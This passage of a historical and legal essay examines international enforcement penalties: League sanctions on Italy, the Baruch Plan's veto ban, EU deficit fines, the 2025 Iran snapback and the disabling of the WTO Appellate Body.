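3. a ban on importing Italian goods;
4. an embargo on certain exports to Italy;
5. mutual support for members that lost trade.

Governments could not use their existing trade treaties with Italy as an excuse. Time's *The League Sanctions* reported the prevailing opinion in Geneva that the Covenant overrode any treaty that conflicted with it. But the plan fell well short of the total boycott in Article 16, and other delegations blocked a British proposal to end all sales to Italy.

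Each measure still had to be put into domestic law. Ireland, for example, reproduced the proposals in a schedule to an act of 1935 (Irish Statute Book). The import ban was due to take effect after 18 November, more than six weeks into the war. It had small exceptions for goods already in transit, travellers' belongings, books and newspapers.

A committee of fifty-two states approved the sanctions against Italy, but Austria and Hungary refused to apply them. Papers Past's *Embargo on Key Products to Italy* reports that the Romanian delegate, Nicolae Titulescu, wanted to punish both, but the committee only forbade them from profiteering. It also dropped a proposal to buy less from countries outside the League that took over the lost trade with Italy. In effect, members had given up trying to control the trade of non-members, even though the last part of Article 16's boycott required such control.

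Germany, which had just completed its withdrawal from the League, stayed neutral. According to Papers Past's *Italy Worried*, it said it would restrict exports only if an extraordinary increase threatened its economy. American exporters ignored President Roosevelt's warning against trading with either side. A headline in a report carried by Papers Past said American exports to Italy had risen by 600 per cent. The figure came early in the war and mostly concerned materials shipped from southern ports, so it is weak evidence about Italy's trade as a whole.

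### Oil and the Hoare-Laval plan

The export embargo covered rubber, tin, iron ore and several metals used in making steel, but not oil, coal or finished steel. The official reason was that non-members could easily supply these goods, so an embargo would hurt League exporters without stopping Italy. League members also feared war, because Italy had warned that it would regard an oil embargo as a hostile act.

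In December 1935, as governments were preparing to reconsider an oil embargo on Italy, the British foreign secretary, Samuel Hoare, and the French prime minister, Pierre Laval, agreed on a peace plan in Paris. It would have given Italy large parts of Ethiopia and economic control over much of the rest, in return for an outlet to the sea for Ethiopia. Britain and France, two of the governments on which enforcement depended, were offering Italy much of what it was fighting for while still formally imposing sanctions on it. After French newspapers published the details, the plan caused such an outcry in Britain that Hoare resigned and the government abandoned it, but the oil embargo had lost its momentum.

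On 12 February 1936 a League committee of experts reported that an oil embargo on Italy would take effect in three to three and a half months if the United States helped, according to a chronology on ibiblio, an online library. The estimate allowed for Italy's consumption, its stocks and supplies already at sea. An embargo starting that day would therefore have taken effect in the middle or second half of May, after Italian troops entered the Ethiopian capital, Addis Ababa, on 5 May. If members had stopped supplying oil on 18 November 1935, when they stopped importing Italian goods, the same estimate would put the shortage in late February or early March, although Italy might have had larger stocks at that point. Because members had delayed, an oil embargo could probably no longer have stopped the invasion by the time the experts reported.

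In *1935 sanctions against Italy*, Ristuccia tested the claim that Britain and France could have stopped Italy without American help or a naval blockade. Using coal consumption figures from Italy's industrial census of 1937–38, Ristuccia concluded that Italian industry could have survived a League embargo on coal as long as Germany remained a supplier. A fuller text of the paper modeled monthly demand for crude oil and similarly found that an oil embargo's success would have depended entirely on how Washington defined the "normal peace-time supply" it would allow its exporters to sell.

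The estimates come from data gathered after the war, when Italy had already tried to reduce its dependence on imports, so they may understate its weakness in 1935. Mussolini reportedly told Hitler in 1938 that an oil embargo would have forced him to leave Ethiopia within a week. But he was flattering an ally who had stayed out of the sanctions, and the League's experts thought an embargo would take much longer to work.

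The sanctions that members did adopt worked slowly. Refusing Italian exports reduced Italy's foreign currency earnings, but Italy could still pay for imports in gold while its reserves lasted. Its trade with participating states fell sharply, its gold reserves shrank, and in February the Fascist Grand Council declared foreign trade a matter of public interest that justified direct state control. None of this stopped the army, and Britain left the Suez Canal open to Italian troopships, although closing it would have cut the direct sea route to the war.

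Sanctions ended on 15 July 1936. They had damaged relations with Italy without saving Ethiopia, and EBSCO's *League of Nations Applies Economic Sanctions Against Italy* counts the episode among the causes of the Rome–Berlin Axis. The episode fits Guzman and Meyer's point about penalties between states, since the sanctioning countries lost trade and a possible ally while Ethiopia gained almost nothing.

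### The retreat from Article 16

On 1 July 1936, while sanctions against Italy were still in force, Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and Switzerland jointly declared that as long as members applied the Covenant so incompletely, they would take this into account in deciding how far Article 16 bound them. In 1938 the Council accepted that Switzerland would take no part in sanctions of any kind. That July the Nordic countries, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg declared at Copenhagen that sanctions were optional. In September the British government told the Assembly that it saw no automatic obligation to impose economic or military measures.

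Members could also withdraw, though they had to give two years' notice and fulfil their obligations before leaving. Paraguay gave notice in February 1935 because of what it considered a discriminatory embargo during its war with Bolivia, according to the chronology on ibiblio. Italy gave notice in December 1937, long after the sanctions had ended, and kept paying its contributions until its membership expired.

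### Was automatic punishment the obstacle?

One explanation for this history is that states would never have accepted automatic punishment, whoever applied it. The Senate's votes support this explanation, since the only version of the Covenant to win a majority there left war and boycotts to Congress. So do the 1921 resolutions, in which states that had already ratified Article 16 reinterpreted its penalties because they found them too rigid, even though they had to apply the penalties themselves, without an outside enforcer.

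Rigid penalties cannot explain the failure over Ethiopia, however, because members had given them up fourteen years earlier. In 1935 governments could choose their own measures and still left out the one most likely to hurt Italy. The second explanation, that Britain and France were unwilling to risk a war, fits the events much better. It also explains why members found Italy in breach in four days over Ethiopia but never found Japan in breach over Manchuria, though the rules were the same and neither country had declared war. Italy was closer, weaker and more exposed to British sea power.

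The small states' declarations also fit this explanation. By 1936 little about the sanctions was still automatic, and these states worried instead about having to offend a powerful neighbour by supporting sanctions that the great powers might abandon.

Dislike of automatic penalties explains why the outcome depended so heavily on what Britain and France wanted. The original Article 16 would have required them to stop all trade with Italy from the start, including oil, and they could not have exempted oil without openly breaking the treaty. But this harsher duty might also have made them less willing to find a breach. A government that had to cut off all trade as soon as it recognised an illegal war had a strong reason to call the fighting something else, as members did over Manchuria.

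## Penalties that no single state could veto: the Baruch Plan, EU deficit fines and the Iran snapback

Under the League's 1921 resolutions, a government could spare an aggressor by doing nothing. Later treaty designers tried to make inaction lead to punishment instead, mainly through reversed voting.

Suppose a council of fifteen states needs nine votes to act. On a proposed penalty, six states vote in favour, five vote against and four abstain. Under an ordinary rule the penalty fails because it is three votes short. Under a reversed rule it takes effect, because its opponents need nine votes to stop it and have only five. Abstentions therefore help the accused state under the ordinary rule but hurt it under the reversed rule.

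Governments often abstain from votes to punish one another, because a minister who votes to fine a neighbour may need its support the following month. Reversed voting allows governments that quietly favour a penalty to let it pass by abstaining. It also gives considerable power to whoever writes the proposal, because the proposal can stand with very little active support. The World Trade Organization went furthest, since its members could stop a ruling only by a consensus that included the side that had won.

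### The veto in the UN Charter

The founders of the United Nations chose almost the opposite rule in 1945. The Security Council can impose sanctions or authorize force only if none of its five permanent members (Britain, China, France, the United States and the Soviet Union, whose seat Russia now holds) votes against. A permanent member involved in a dispute must abstain when the Council recommends a peaceful settlement, but it may vote on sanctions against itself. The League had been stricter, since it did not count Japan's vote over Manchuria.

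The United States wanted the veto as much as anyone. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, quotes an account of how American planners spent a long time looking for a formula that would let the Security Council override one permanent member. They gave up because the administration would not let the Council send American forces into action without American consent. Officials also assumed that Congress would never give so much authority to an untried organization.

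The Senate approved the Charter in July 1945 by 89 votes to 2. The veto was only part of the reason, because a second world war had changed many minds since 1920. But it removed the fear behind Lodge's reservations, that foreigners could commit American soldiers, even though the president's delegate held the veto rather than Congress.

### An atomic authority with no veto on punishment

Less than a year after that vote, the United States proposed giving up the veto on one subject, atomic energy. President Truman had appointed the financier Bernard Baruch to represent the country on the new twelve-member UN Atomic Energy Commission, which had to find a way of keeping atomic energy peaceful. On 14 June 1946, he proposed an International Atomic Development Authority in *The Baruch Plan* (Baruch, 1946). It would own or manage every atomic activity that could threaten world security, starting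 with uranium and thorium, and would license and inspect the rest. No one else could lawfully run a dangerous plant, so a government running one would itself be a warning sign.

Most of this came from a report written a few months earlier by a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, and a panel of consultants under David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company. Baruch added the penalties. He listed five violations, including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants and wilfully interfering with its work, and wanted punishment to be as immediate and certain as possible. He told the commission that "there must be no veto to protect those who violate their solemn agreements".

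As the Americans later explained Baruch's proposal, the Security Council would still decide how to respond to a serious violation, and a penalty would need a majority vote. The accused and its allies would lose only their power to veto it. The proposal did not use reversed voting, in which a penalty takes effect unless enough members vote against it.

Baruch argued that penalties had to come quickly. The consultants had imagined a country, Ruritania, whose ruler sends soldiers to seize an atomic plant. They estimated that he would need about a year to build a bomb, during which the other members could go to war with conventional weapons, attacking the plant first. Baruch thought the warning might be as short as three months, too little for a long debate in the Council.

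The American delegation argued that no state would lose its veto against its will, because each would accept the treaty freely. Hathaway defends delegation in general on the same grounds. But giving up the veto would have been far more dangerous for the Soviet Union than for the United States, because in 1946 the United States, unlike the Soviet Union, could usually count on a majority in UN bodies.

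### The Soviet answer and the vote of December 1946

Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that states first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones, then set up controls. Under the American plan, the United States would keep its bombs until the controls worked, and Baruch never fixed a date for giving them up. In July, Gromyko told the commission that his government would accept nothing that weakened the unanimity of the permanent members on questions of peace and security.

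On 30 December the commission adopted a report based on the American plan, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining (Kihss, *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0*, 1946). According to a cable the Australian delegation sent home that evening, Gromyko's main objections were that the report did not place atomic control within the Security Council system, that its proposals on the veto amounted to revising the Charter, and that a ban on atomic weapons should have come first (*Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs*, 1946).

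The report barred the veto from the Authority's work. Mexico had proposed especially broad wording, under which no government could use a veto "or otherwise" obstruct control or inspection (United Nations, 1946). But the commission could only advise. Its report went to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union still had its veto, and the Council sent the matter back in March 1947 without settling it.

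By July 1947 the commission's members had agreed that nobody should have a veto over the agency's daily operations, according to the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control*. They postponed the question of punishment indefinitely. That year the Soviet Union also proposed letting the control body decide by majority "in appropriate cases". Wu cites the historian Bernhard Bechhoefer's view that the Americans missed a chance to find out which cases Moscow meant. The commission admitted deadlock in May 1948, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

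The American atomic monopoly and the prospect of foreign managers working inside the Soviet Union were probably larger obstacles to the Baruch Plan than its ban on vetoing penalties. But the ban was the easiest part to oppose. *The Failure of the U.N. Atomic Energy Commission*, an article in the University of Chicago Law Review, reports that Gromyko could discuss the veto at once in June 1946 but was plainly unprepared to discuss the rest of the plan. Bechhoefer thought Baruch's insistence on the ban let the Soviets reject the plan "for the wrong reason".

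Soviet documents suggest the same. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes an October 1946 cable in which the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, linked the atomic talks to those on general disarmament. The Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* leave it doubtful that Molotov and Stalin thought an agreement possible or even desirable. The Soviet crash programme to build a bomb continued throughout the talks, according to the Department of Energy's *International Control*.

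### Doubts in Washington

Baruch first had to win support at home for penalties. Acheson's and Lilienthal's groups unanimously opposed them as politically unworkable at the time. Baruch took the matter to the secretary of state and eventually got Truman's approval. Senators on the atomic energy committee seemed to welcome the plan when he briefed them two days before his speech, but no treaty ever came to a vote.

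American military leaders disagreed about sanctions. General Eisenhower and Admiral Nimitz doubted that they would work or that other states would accept them. Admiral William Leahy, Truman's chief of staff, told Baruch that only fear of punishment would make states comply, and wanted a majority of the Security Council to be able to impose penalties. He expected that it would be difficult to get the veto repealed.

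Acheson had not changed his mind by November. Ross, in *Memorandum of Conversation*, recorded three hours of his objections. Acheson said that no marshal or sheriff could enforce the law among states and that no sanction was automatic. The only violator that worried Americans was the Soviet Union. If it broke the treaty, the world would split into two blocs of roughly equal strength, the situation they already faced without a treaty. He also had definite information that the British disagreed with Baruch, and he said that one of Baruch's own advisers was sick of arguing about sanctions and the veto.

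Time's *The Inflexibles* put the objection more bluntly, arguing that a nation immoral enough to commit a major violation would probably be immoral enough to refuse punishment. This is a little overstated, because a small state can be punished against its will and the prospect of punishment may deter even a strong one. But Acheson was surely right about punishing an equal power. Abolishing the veto would have settled who could authorize a war with the Soviet Union without making that war less dangerous.

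### Fines for excessive deficits

The euro's founders faced a less frightening form of cheating. Countries that share a currency also share some of the cost when one of them borrows too much. The EU treaties therefore set a reference value for government deficits of 3 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year. A country with a GDP of €1 trillion can normally borrow no more than €30 billion a year. The treaties allow exceptional and temporary overshoots, and set a separate reference value of 60 per cent of GDP for government debt.

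At first, each step towards a fine needed a qualified majority of finance ministers in the Council, where the member governments meet. In November 2003 the ministers declined to move the procedures against France and Germany to the next stage, although the Commission, the EU's executive, had recommended it. The EU's highest court annulled part of their decision but did not force them to adopt the Commission's recommendations.

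The 2011 reform reversed the vote on sanctions for countries that use the euro. Its preamble states outright that the Council's role should be limited. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1173/2011 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), a fine for failing to correct a deficit comes about as follows:

1. The Council decides that a country has not taken effective action to correct its excessive deficit.
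2. Within 20 days, the Commission recommends a fine of 0.2 per cent of the previous year's GDP.
3. The fine stands unless a qualified majority in the Council rejects it within 10 days.
4. The Commission may recommend a smaller fine or none, because of exceptional economic circumstances or at the country's reasoned request.

A qualified majority here means 55 per cent of the voting states, representing at least 65 per cent of their population. Only euro countries vote, excluding the state facing the fine. In 2016, Germany and France together had about half the population of the states entitled to vote on a fine for Spain. With one ally, they could have blocked the fine under the old rule, while under the new rule the same three states could have ensured that it stood.

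Even so, the reversal comes late in the procedure. The fine depends on an earlier finding by the Council, which under the treaty requires an ordinary qualified majority. In a separate 2012 treaty, euro governments promised to back the Commission's proposals at the earlier stages too, unless a qualified majority of them objected.

### Zero for Spain and Portugal

Spain's deficit in 2015 was 5.1 per cent of GDP and Portugal's was 4.4 per cent. On 12 July 2016 the Council found that neither had taken effective action, which for the first time obliged the Commission to recommend fines under the new rule. Spain's GDP was about €1.08 trillion, so its fine could have reached about €2.16 billion, and Portugal's could have been roughly €360 million.

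Both governments sent in reasoned requests. On 27 July the Commission recommended that the fines be zero, citing the difficult economy, the two countries' reforms and their promises to comply. The Council accepted this in August and gave both countries more time. Spain had a caretaker government after two inconclusive elections, and Britain had voted to leave the EU only weeks before, so few politicians wanted a quarrel over money. Press reports at the time said that even Germany's finance minister, Wolfgang Schäuble, usually the strictest of the ministers, had lobbied commissioners against a fine.

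Reversed voting worked as intended, since ministers could not easily overturn the fine the Commission recommended, but the Commission recommended a fine of zero. A Council majority that wanted to punish Spain would have needed the same 55 and 65 per cent to amend the recommendation. Discretion had moved from the ministers to the Commission, which governments could still lobby for leniency. That May, when journalists asked the Commission's president, Jean-Claude Juncker, why it had given France more leeway on its budget, he answered, "because it is France".

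The Council has imposed fines under a different article of the same regulation, for misreporting deficit or debt figures. It fined Spain about €19 million in 2015 over false accounts in the Valencia region, and Austria about €27 million in 2018 over false accounts in Salzburg. These fines need an ordinary vote in favour. Ministers seem to have found it easier to fine a government for a regional authority's bad accounts than for a budget on which it had fought an election.

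### The deficit rules since 2020

The EU suspended its budget limits during the pandemic, from 2020 to the end of 2023, and rewrote much of the system in 2024. Each government now agrees a multi-year spending path. The general fine for excessive deficits fell to at most 0.05 per cent of GDP every six months, on the theory that the Commission would be more willing to impose a smaller penalty. At Spain's 2015 GDP, that would have been about €540 million each half-year. The three 2024 laws did not replace the 2011 regulation or its reversed vote.

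In July 2024 the Council opened deficit procedures against Belgium, France, Italy, Hungary, Malta, Poland and Slovakia, and a year later it added Austria. Late in 2025 the Commission concluded that Finland's deficit also justified a procedure. Romania had been in one since 2020, and in 2025 the Council found that it had not taken effective action. The fine introduced in 2011 could not apply because Romania does not use the euro.

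No country had paid a fine for its deficit by the start of 2026. By then governments had agreed to let members exceed their spending paths by up to 1.5 per cent of GDP a year for defence, and more than a dozen had taken up the offer. An exception of that size, made for good reasons, makes the Commission even less likely to recommend a fine for a modest overshoot.

### A vote on continuing relief

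In July 2015 Iran agreed with Britain, China, France, Germany, Russia, the United States and the European Union to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions, under the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA). The Western governments wanted to be able to restore UN sanctions if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could veto a new sanctions resolution.

Resolution 2231 prevented any single state from vetoing the return of UN sanctions on Iran. The Security Council adopted it unanimously, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). Paragraph 11, reproduced on the reference website The Procedure of the UN Security Council, let any state in the nuclear deal notify the Council of "significant non-performance" by another. The Council then had 30 days to vote on a resolution to continue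 the sanctions relief. If that resolution failed, even because of a veto, the old sanctions returned.

A permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions alone, by vetoing the resolution that would have kept them lifted. Iran's friends could not prevent the vote by refusing to propose a text. Under a rule recalled in the draft resolution of September 2025, published by the Jewish Virtual Library, the Council's president had to submit one if no member did so within ten days. The arrangement went further than the EU's, since one state could defeat the other fourteen. It also appears to have been the first time the Council let an individual state end a measure in this way.

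The US Congress also handled the deal through a kind of reversed vote. President Obama did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty, and under a law passed in spring 2015 it could go ahead unless Congress passed a resolution of disapproval. That September, 58 senators voted to move to a final vote on disapproval and 42 voted against, leaving opponents two short of the 60 votes they needed. The agreement thus took effect even though most senators opposed it, and a later president could withdraw without asking them, as Donald Trump did in 2018.

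### August and September 2025

The United States made the first attempt at a snapback in 2020, after it had left the deal, by notifying the Security Council that Iran was in breach. It argued, in a document issued by the United Nations (2020), that the resolution named it as a participant and that leaving a non-binding political deal could not change the resolution. Thirteen of the other fourteen Council members rejected the claim. Washington declared the sanctions restored, but hardly any states applied them. The resolution did not specify who would decide whether a notification was valid, and the League's Article 16 had a similar gap.

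Britain, France and Germany had stayed in the deal, which gave them a far stronger claim to trigger the snapback. They notified the Council on 28 August 2025, seven weeks before the power was due to expire. By then Iran held much more uranium than the deal allowed, enriched to much higher levels, and had restricted inspections after Israeli and American attacks that June. The three offered to delay the sanctions if Iran readmitted inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with Washington, but the two sides did not reach an agreement.

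South Korea, which held the presidency, put the required resolution to the vote on 19 September. *UN Security Council rejects bid to continue Iran sanctions relief* (Mishra, 2025) reports that only Algeria, China, Pakistan and Russia voted for it, while nine members voted against and Guyana and South Korea abstained. The resolution needed nine votes in favour (Amiri, *UN Security Council votes against lifting Iran snapback sanctions*), so it would have failed even without the Western powers' vetoes. A proposal to extend the relief failed with the same votes on 26 September (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*), and the earlier resolutions were back in force two days later (Arms Control Association, *UN Security Council Resolutions on Iran*).

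### Sanctions that some members do not recognize

Iran, Russia and China denied that the snapback was legally valid. According to a document circulated by the United Nations (2025), the Europeans first had to exhaust the deal's dispute-settlement procedure. The Europeans replied that they had started that procedure in January 2020 and that it had not resolved the dispute. In a letter, Iran's Mission to the United Nations said the notification had no legal effect and argued that the two September votes showed the Council had no consensus on its validity.

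The procedural complaint is serious, since the resolution did refer to the deal's procedure and no court has ruled on whether the Europeans had done enough. The argument from the votes is weak because Resolution 2231 did not require a consensus to restore sanctions, and Russia and China had accepted that in 2015. Both votes would have shown a large majority against Iran even under ordinary rules.

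The restored resolutions ban arms sales to Iran and require states to freeze the assets of listed people and companies. They also forbid Iran to enrich uranium or work on missiles that could carry nuclear weapons. They do not ban purchases of Iranian oil. The European Union, Britain, Japan and Turkey moved within days to apply them. Russia and China refused, and opposed reviving the committee and expert panel that had monitored compliance. Russia's ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said in October that Council members were living in two parallel realities, one in which the snapback had happened and one in which it had not.

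On 18 October, the date on which Resolution 2231 would have expired, Iran, Russia and China declared the matter closed. Iran also said that a September agreement on resuming inspections no longer applied. The three European governments had followed the procedure for restoring the penalty, but they could not make China, the largest buyer of Iran's oil, or Russia, one of its main arms suppliers, honour it. They also had less access to Iran's nuclear sites than before.

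### Who agrees to lose a veto

| | Baruch Plan | EU deficit fines | Iran snapback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process? | The Authority reports a violation | The Commission, after a Council finding | Any state in the deal |
| What stops the penalty? | No majority for it in the Security Council | A qualified majority against it | A new resolution that no permanent member vetoes |
| Who carries it out? | UN members, if necessary by war | The fined country pays | Each UN member, under its own laws |
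| What happened? | Never adopted | Adopted, no deficit fine imposed | Used once successfully, then disputed |

Governments accepted these rules when they did not expect to be penalized or thought they could negotiate their way out of a penalty. Russia and China gave up their veto over the return of sanctions on Iran but kept it for sanctions on themselves. Euro governments accepted reversed voting on fines that the Commission could waive at their request. The Soviet Union would have been the most likely target of the Baruch Plan and had no such protection. Iran does not fit this pattern as well, because it accepted a mechanism aimed at itself. But it received large economic benefits immediately, and it stated in the deal that it would treat a return of sanctions as grounds for abandoning its own commitments.

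None of the three designs blocked all five ways of stopping an enforcer. Under the snapback, other governments used two of them on Iran's behalf, by refusing to apply the sanctions at home and by obstructing the bodies that would monitor them. A fined euro country could in theory have refused to pay, though the EU could withhold money due to that country. Spain and Portugal never had to consider refusing, because persuading the Commission was easier.

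## The WTO Appellate Body: accepted in 1994, disabled in 2019

Governments operated under the WTO's form of reversed voting for almost 25 years. The WTO's predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which set the rules for most world trade from 1948 to 1994, had no court. Its members could appoint a panel of experts to hear a complaint that a government had broken the rules, but they acted by consensus, which included the accused government. That government could delay the panel and, if it lost, block adoption of the panel's report, which then had no legal force. Most losing governments eventually gave way. Retaliation also needed consensus, and GATT members authorized it only once, for the Netherlands against the United States in 1952.

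American officials disliked this arrangement because the United States won most of its cases but often could not make the loser comply. In 1988 Congress made effective dispute settlement a leading objective for US negotiators. Other governments objected to Section 301 of the US Trade Act of 1974, which let the United States decide for itself that a trading partner had behaved unfairly and then impose tariffs.

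### How rulings became automatic

Both sides got much of what they wanted from the Uruguay Round, the talks that created the WTO. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994) obliges members to bring their complaints to the organization instead of declaring a breach on their own authority. In return, complainants gained what Hudec (1999), in *The New WTO Dispute Settlement Procedure*, describes as an automatic right to a tribunal and automatically binding rulings. A case runs as follows:

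1. If talks fail, the complaining government asks for a panel. The accused can block the first request, but at the next meeting the panel goes ahead unless everyone present opposes it.
2. Members adopt the panel's report within 60 days unless a party appeals or all of them agree to reject it.
3. After an appeal, the Appellate Body's report binds both parties unless all members agree within 30 days to reject it.
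4. The loser has a reasonable time to comply, normally no more than 15 months. If it does not comply, the winner may withdraw trade concessions worth as much as the harm it suffers, again unless everyone objects.

Lawyers call this rule negative consensus. The winner can always save its ruling by objecting to its rejection, and members have never rejected one.

Since a losing government could no longer block a bad ruling, negotiators gave it the right to appeal. The Appellate Body has seven seats, and three members hear each case. Members serve four-year terms, renewable once, and may consider only questions of law. Like the panels, they may not "add to or diminish" the rights and obligations in the agreements.

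All WTO members sit on the Dispute Settlement Body, which appoints Appellate Body members by ordinary consensus. The rules require vacancies to be filled as they arise, but do not provide for a government refusing to agree. The WTO's charter allows votes on many matters when consensus fails, but not on decisions of the Dispute Settlement Body. Each government had therefore given up the power to block a ruling against itself but kept the power to block appointments to the Appellate Body.

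### Persuading Congress

President Clinton sent the agreements to Congress as an ordinary bill under a "fast track" procedure. Both chambers would vote yes or no, without amendments, as the conservative Heritage Foundation's *A Guide to the New GATT Agreement* (May 1994) explained. The consumer campaigner Ralph Nader and others feared that panels in Geneva would undo American laws. A second Heritage paper, *The Real Threat to U.S. Sovereignty*, distinguished whether the WTO could change US law from whether membership could put pressure on Congress to "go along".

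Under the implementing act, any part of the agreements that conflicts with US law has no effect, and private parties cannot sue on the basis of the agreements. A federal agency may change a regulation to comply with a ruling only after consulting Congress. A WTO ruling against the United States therefore does not change American law until American officials act. The act could not remove the pressure to comply, which comes from tariffs that other governments impose on American exports. Senator Borah had feared similar pressure on Congress from the League.

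John Jackson, a law professor whose work had helped inspire the WTO, addressed the dispute in his *Testimony prepared for the U.S. Senate Committee on Foreign Relations* in June 1994. He later argued that people who invoked sovereignty were mostly arguing about the allocation of power, meaning which decisions a national government should make and which it should share. He developed the idea in *Sovereignty-Modern* (2003). On this view, the critics were right that the agreements constrained the United States, which had to accept the whole package or stay out, but that did not settle whether it could do better alone. Jackson's approach is more useful than the slogans of 1994, though it makes the choice look easier to revise than it was. Members can correct a court's reading of the agreements only by a three-quarters vote, and they have never done so.

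Congress also gave itself a regular chance to reconsider membership. Every five years, the administration must report on the WTO, and any member of Congress may then introduce a resolution withdrawing approval. The House rejected such resolutions by 363 votes to 56 in 2000 and by 338 to 86 in 2005. A resolution that passed the House would still have needed Senate approval and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. Resolutions introduced in 2020 never reached a vote.

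### Dole's three strikes

These safeguards did not satisfy Senator Bob Dole, the Republican leader, whose support the bill needed. On 23 November 1994 he agreed to back it after the Clinton administration promised to support a commission of five federal appeal judges that would review every WTO ruling against the United States. If the judges found that a tribunal had exceeded its authority or abused its discretion, Congress could tell the president to seek changes to the rules. Three such findings within five years would let any member of Congress propose withdrawal from the WTO, according to a later article defending the plan, carried by IATP, an American farm-policy institute.

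The House passed the implementing bill by 288 votes to 146 and the Senate by 76 to 24, more than the two-thirds a treaty would have required there. In public, diplomats in Geneva mostly called Dole's deal a domestic matter, but Raghavan (1994) reported that several from developing countries privately worried about the system's credibility.

Dole introduced the bill for his commission in January 1995. At a hearing that May, printed as the Senate Finance Committee's *World Trade Organization (WTO) Dispute Settlement Review Commission Act* (1996), Senator Charles Grassley called it a "Congressional escape hatch". Bob Packwood, the committee's chairman, expected the commission's judges to find most American defeats fair, which would help supporters of trade answer protectionists. Curtis Barnette, who ran Bethlehem Steel, was sure that foreign governments would use the WTO to weaken American laws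 against dumping, the sale of exports at unfairly low prices.

The federal judiciary opposed the plan. Judge Stanley Harris told the senators that the appeal courts could not spare five judges and that the Constitution might not let them serve on the commission. Dole replied that it would probably review only two or three adverse rulings a year. Twenty-five years later, the US government put the average at five to six.

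Congress never created the commission, although members proposed it again in *H.R. 1434* in the same Congress, *H.R. 4706* in 2000 and Senator Evan Bayh's *S. 1258* in 2003. The promise had helped to win the vote in 1994, but once the United States had joined, its leaders had less reason to keep it.

### The American case against the Appellate Body

The Peterson Institute for International Economics (2018) described dispute settlement as the "crown jewel" of the trading system, though the American campaign against the Appellate Body was by then well under way. The Office of the United States Trade Representative set out the full case in its *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020). It also objected on constitutional grounds to "a rule imposed by three individuals sitting in Geneva". Some of these complaints are much stronger than others.

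The strongest complaint concerns deadlines. Appeals may never take more than 90 days, yet from 2011 the Appellate Body regularly took longer, in some cases over a year, without asking the parties. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The World Trade Organization's (WTO's) Appellate Body*, its defenders point to its scarce resources. Vacancies later added to the delays, but these began long before the United States blocked any appointments. The Appellate Body had no authority to ignore the limit, though it could have asked members to change it.

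USTR also objected that Appellate Body members finished their cases after their terms had expired, under a rule the body had made for itself. This complaint is weaker, since the rule dated from the 1990s and drew little objection until 2017.

The complaint about precedent is stronger. The WTO's charter reserves authoritative interpretation to the members, but in 2008 the Appellate Body held that panels should follow its earlier rulings unless they had "cogent reasons" not to. A government could therefore be bound by a ruling in a case it had taken no part in. The best reply is that the rules are meant to provide "security and predictability", and traders would have little of either if each panel read the same clause differently. Panels could also depart from earlier rulings, as one did in 2019 when it sided with the United States on a method of calculating dumping.

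That method, called "zeroing", was the subject of the longest quarrel. Suppose a foreign company sells an appliance for $100 at home. In the United States it sells 100 at $90 and another 100 at $115. The average American price is $102.50, which is above the home price, so the company is not dumping. Under zeroing, officials count the $1,000 shortfall on the cheaper sales but treat the $1,500 surplus on the others as zero. They then divide $1,000 by total sales of $20,500 to get a dumping margin of 4.9 per cent, which the importer may have to pay as duty.

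The Appellate Body decided that officials must compare prices for the product as a whole, and first ruled against zeroing in a case India brought against the European Union. USTR answered that the treaty does not ban the method and requires WTO tribunals to accept any permissible reading by a government. This is a respectable legal argument, and some panels agreed with it. Zeroing is harder to defend economically, because officials using it can find dumping even when a company charges Americans more on average than its customers at home.

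USTR's broadest complaint, that the Appellate Body overreached, was partly about state-owned companies. WTO rules restrict subsidies from "a government or any public body", and the Appellate Body held that a company is a public body only if it has governmental authority, so state ownership or control was not enough. The United States thought this let Chinese state companies escape the rules, and one Appellate Body member dissented in its favour. But the text does not define "public body", so a tribunal asked to apply the term had to choose a meaning that one side would regard as new law.

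Peter Sutherland, a former head of GATT and the WTO, wrote in 2000 that gaps in the rules often hid disagreements that negotiators had settled with "creative ambiguity". He urged panels not to fill those gaps. The WTO's negative consensus rule had removed the losing party's power under GATT to block a ruling that did so. Vague wording had therefore become much riskier for governments, as Bradley and Kelley's account of delegation would predict.

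USTR also pointed out that members had brought 155 cases against the United States, more than against any other member, and that it lost up to 90 per cent of those that reached a ruling. The loss rate proves little, because complainants win most WTO cases regardless of the defendant. *Statement on USTR Report on the Appellate Body* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2020) replied that the United States lost so often because it broke the rules so often, citing the tariffs it had imposed under Section 301.

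### From one refusal to an empty bench

In May 2016 the Obama administration refused a second term to Seung Wha Chang, a South Korean member of the Appellate Body, because it objected to rulings he had helped to write. Other governments protested that this threatened the judges' independence, but they filled his seat later that year. From 2017 the Trump administration blocked every new appointment. By October 2018 only three members remained, the minimum needed to hear a case.

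Members tried to address the American complaints. In 2019 New Zealand's ambassador, David Walker, drafted a decision that would have restated the 90-day limit, denied that rulings were binding precedent and told the Appellate Body not to decide more than a dispute required. The United States did not accept it, and USTR later dismissed such proposals as "band-aid solutions" because nobody had explained why the original rules had failed. Two more members' terms expired on 10 December 2019, and the body could take no new appeals (*U.S. Refusal to Appoint Members Renders WTO Appellate Body Unable to Hear*, 2020). The last member left in November 2020.

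The blockade also lets a losing government prevent the adoption of a panel's report indefinitely by appealing it. Members may not adopt a report while an appeal is pending, and there is nobody to hear the appeal. Diplomats call this an appeal "into the void".

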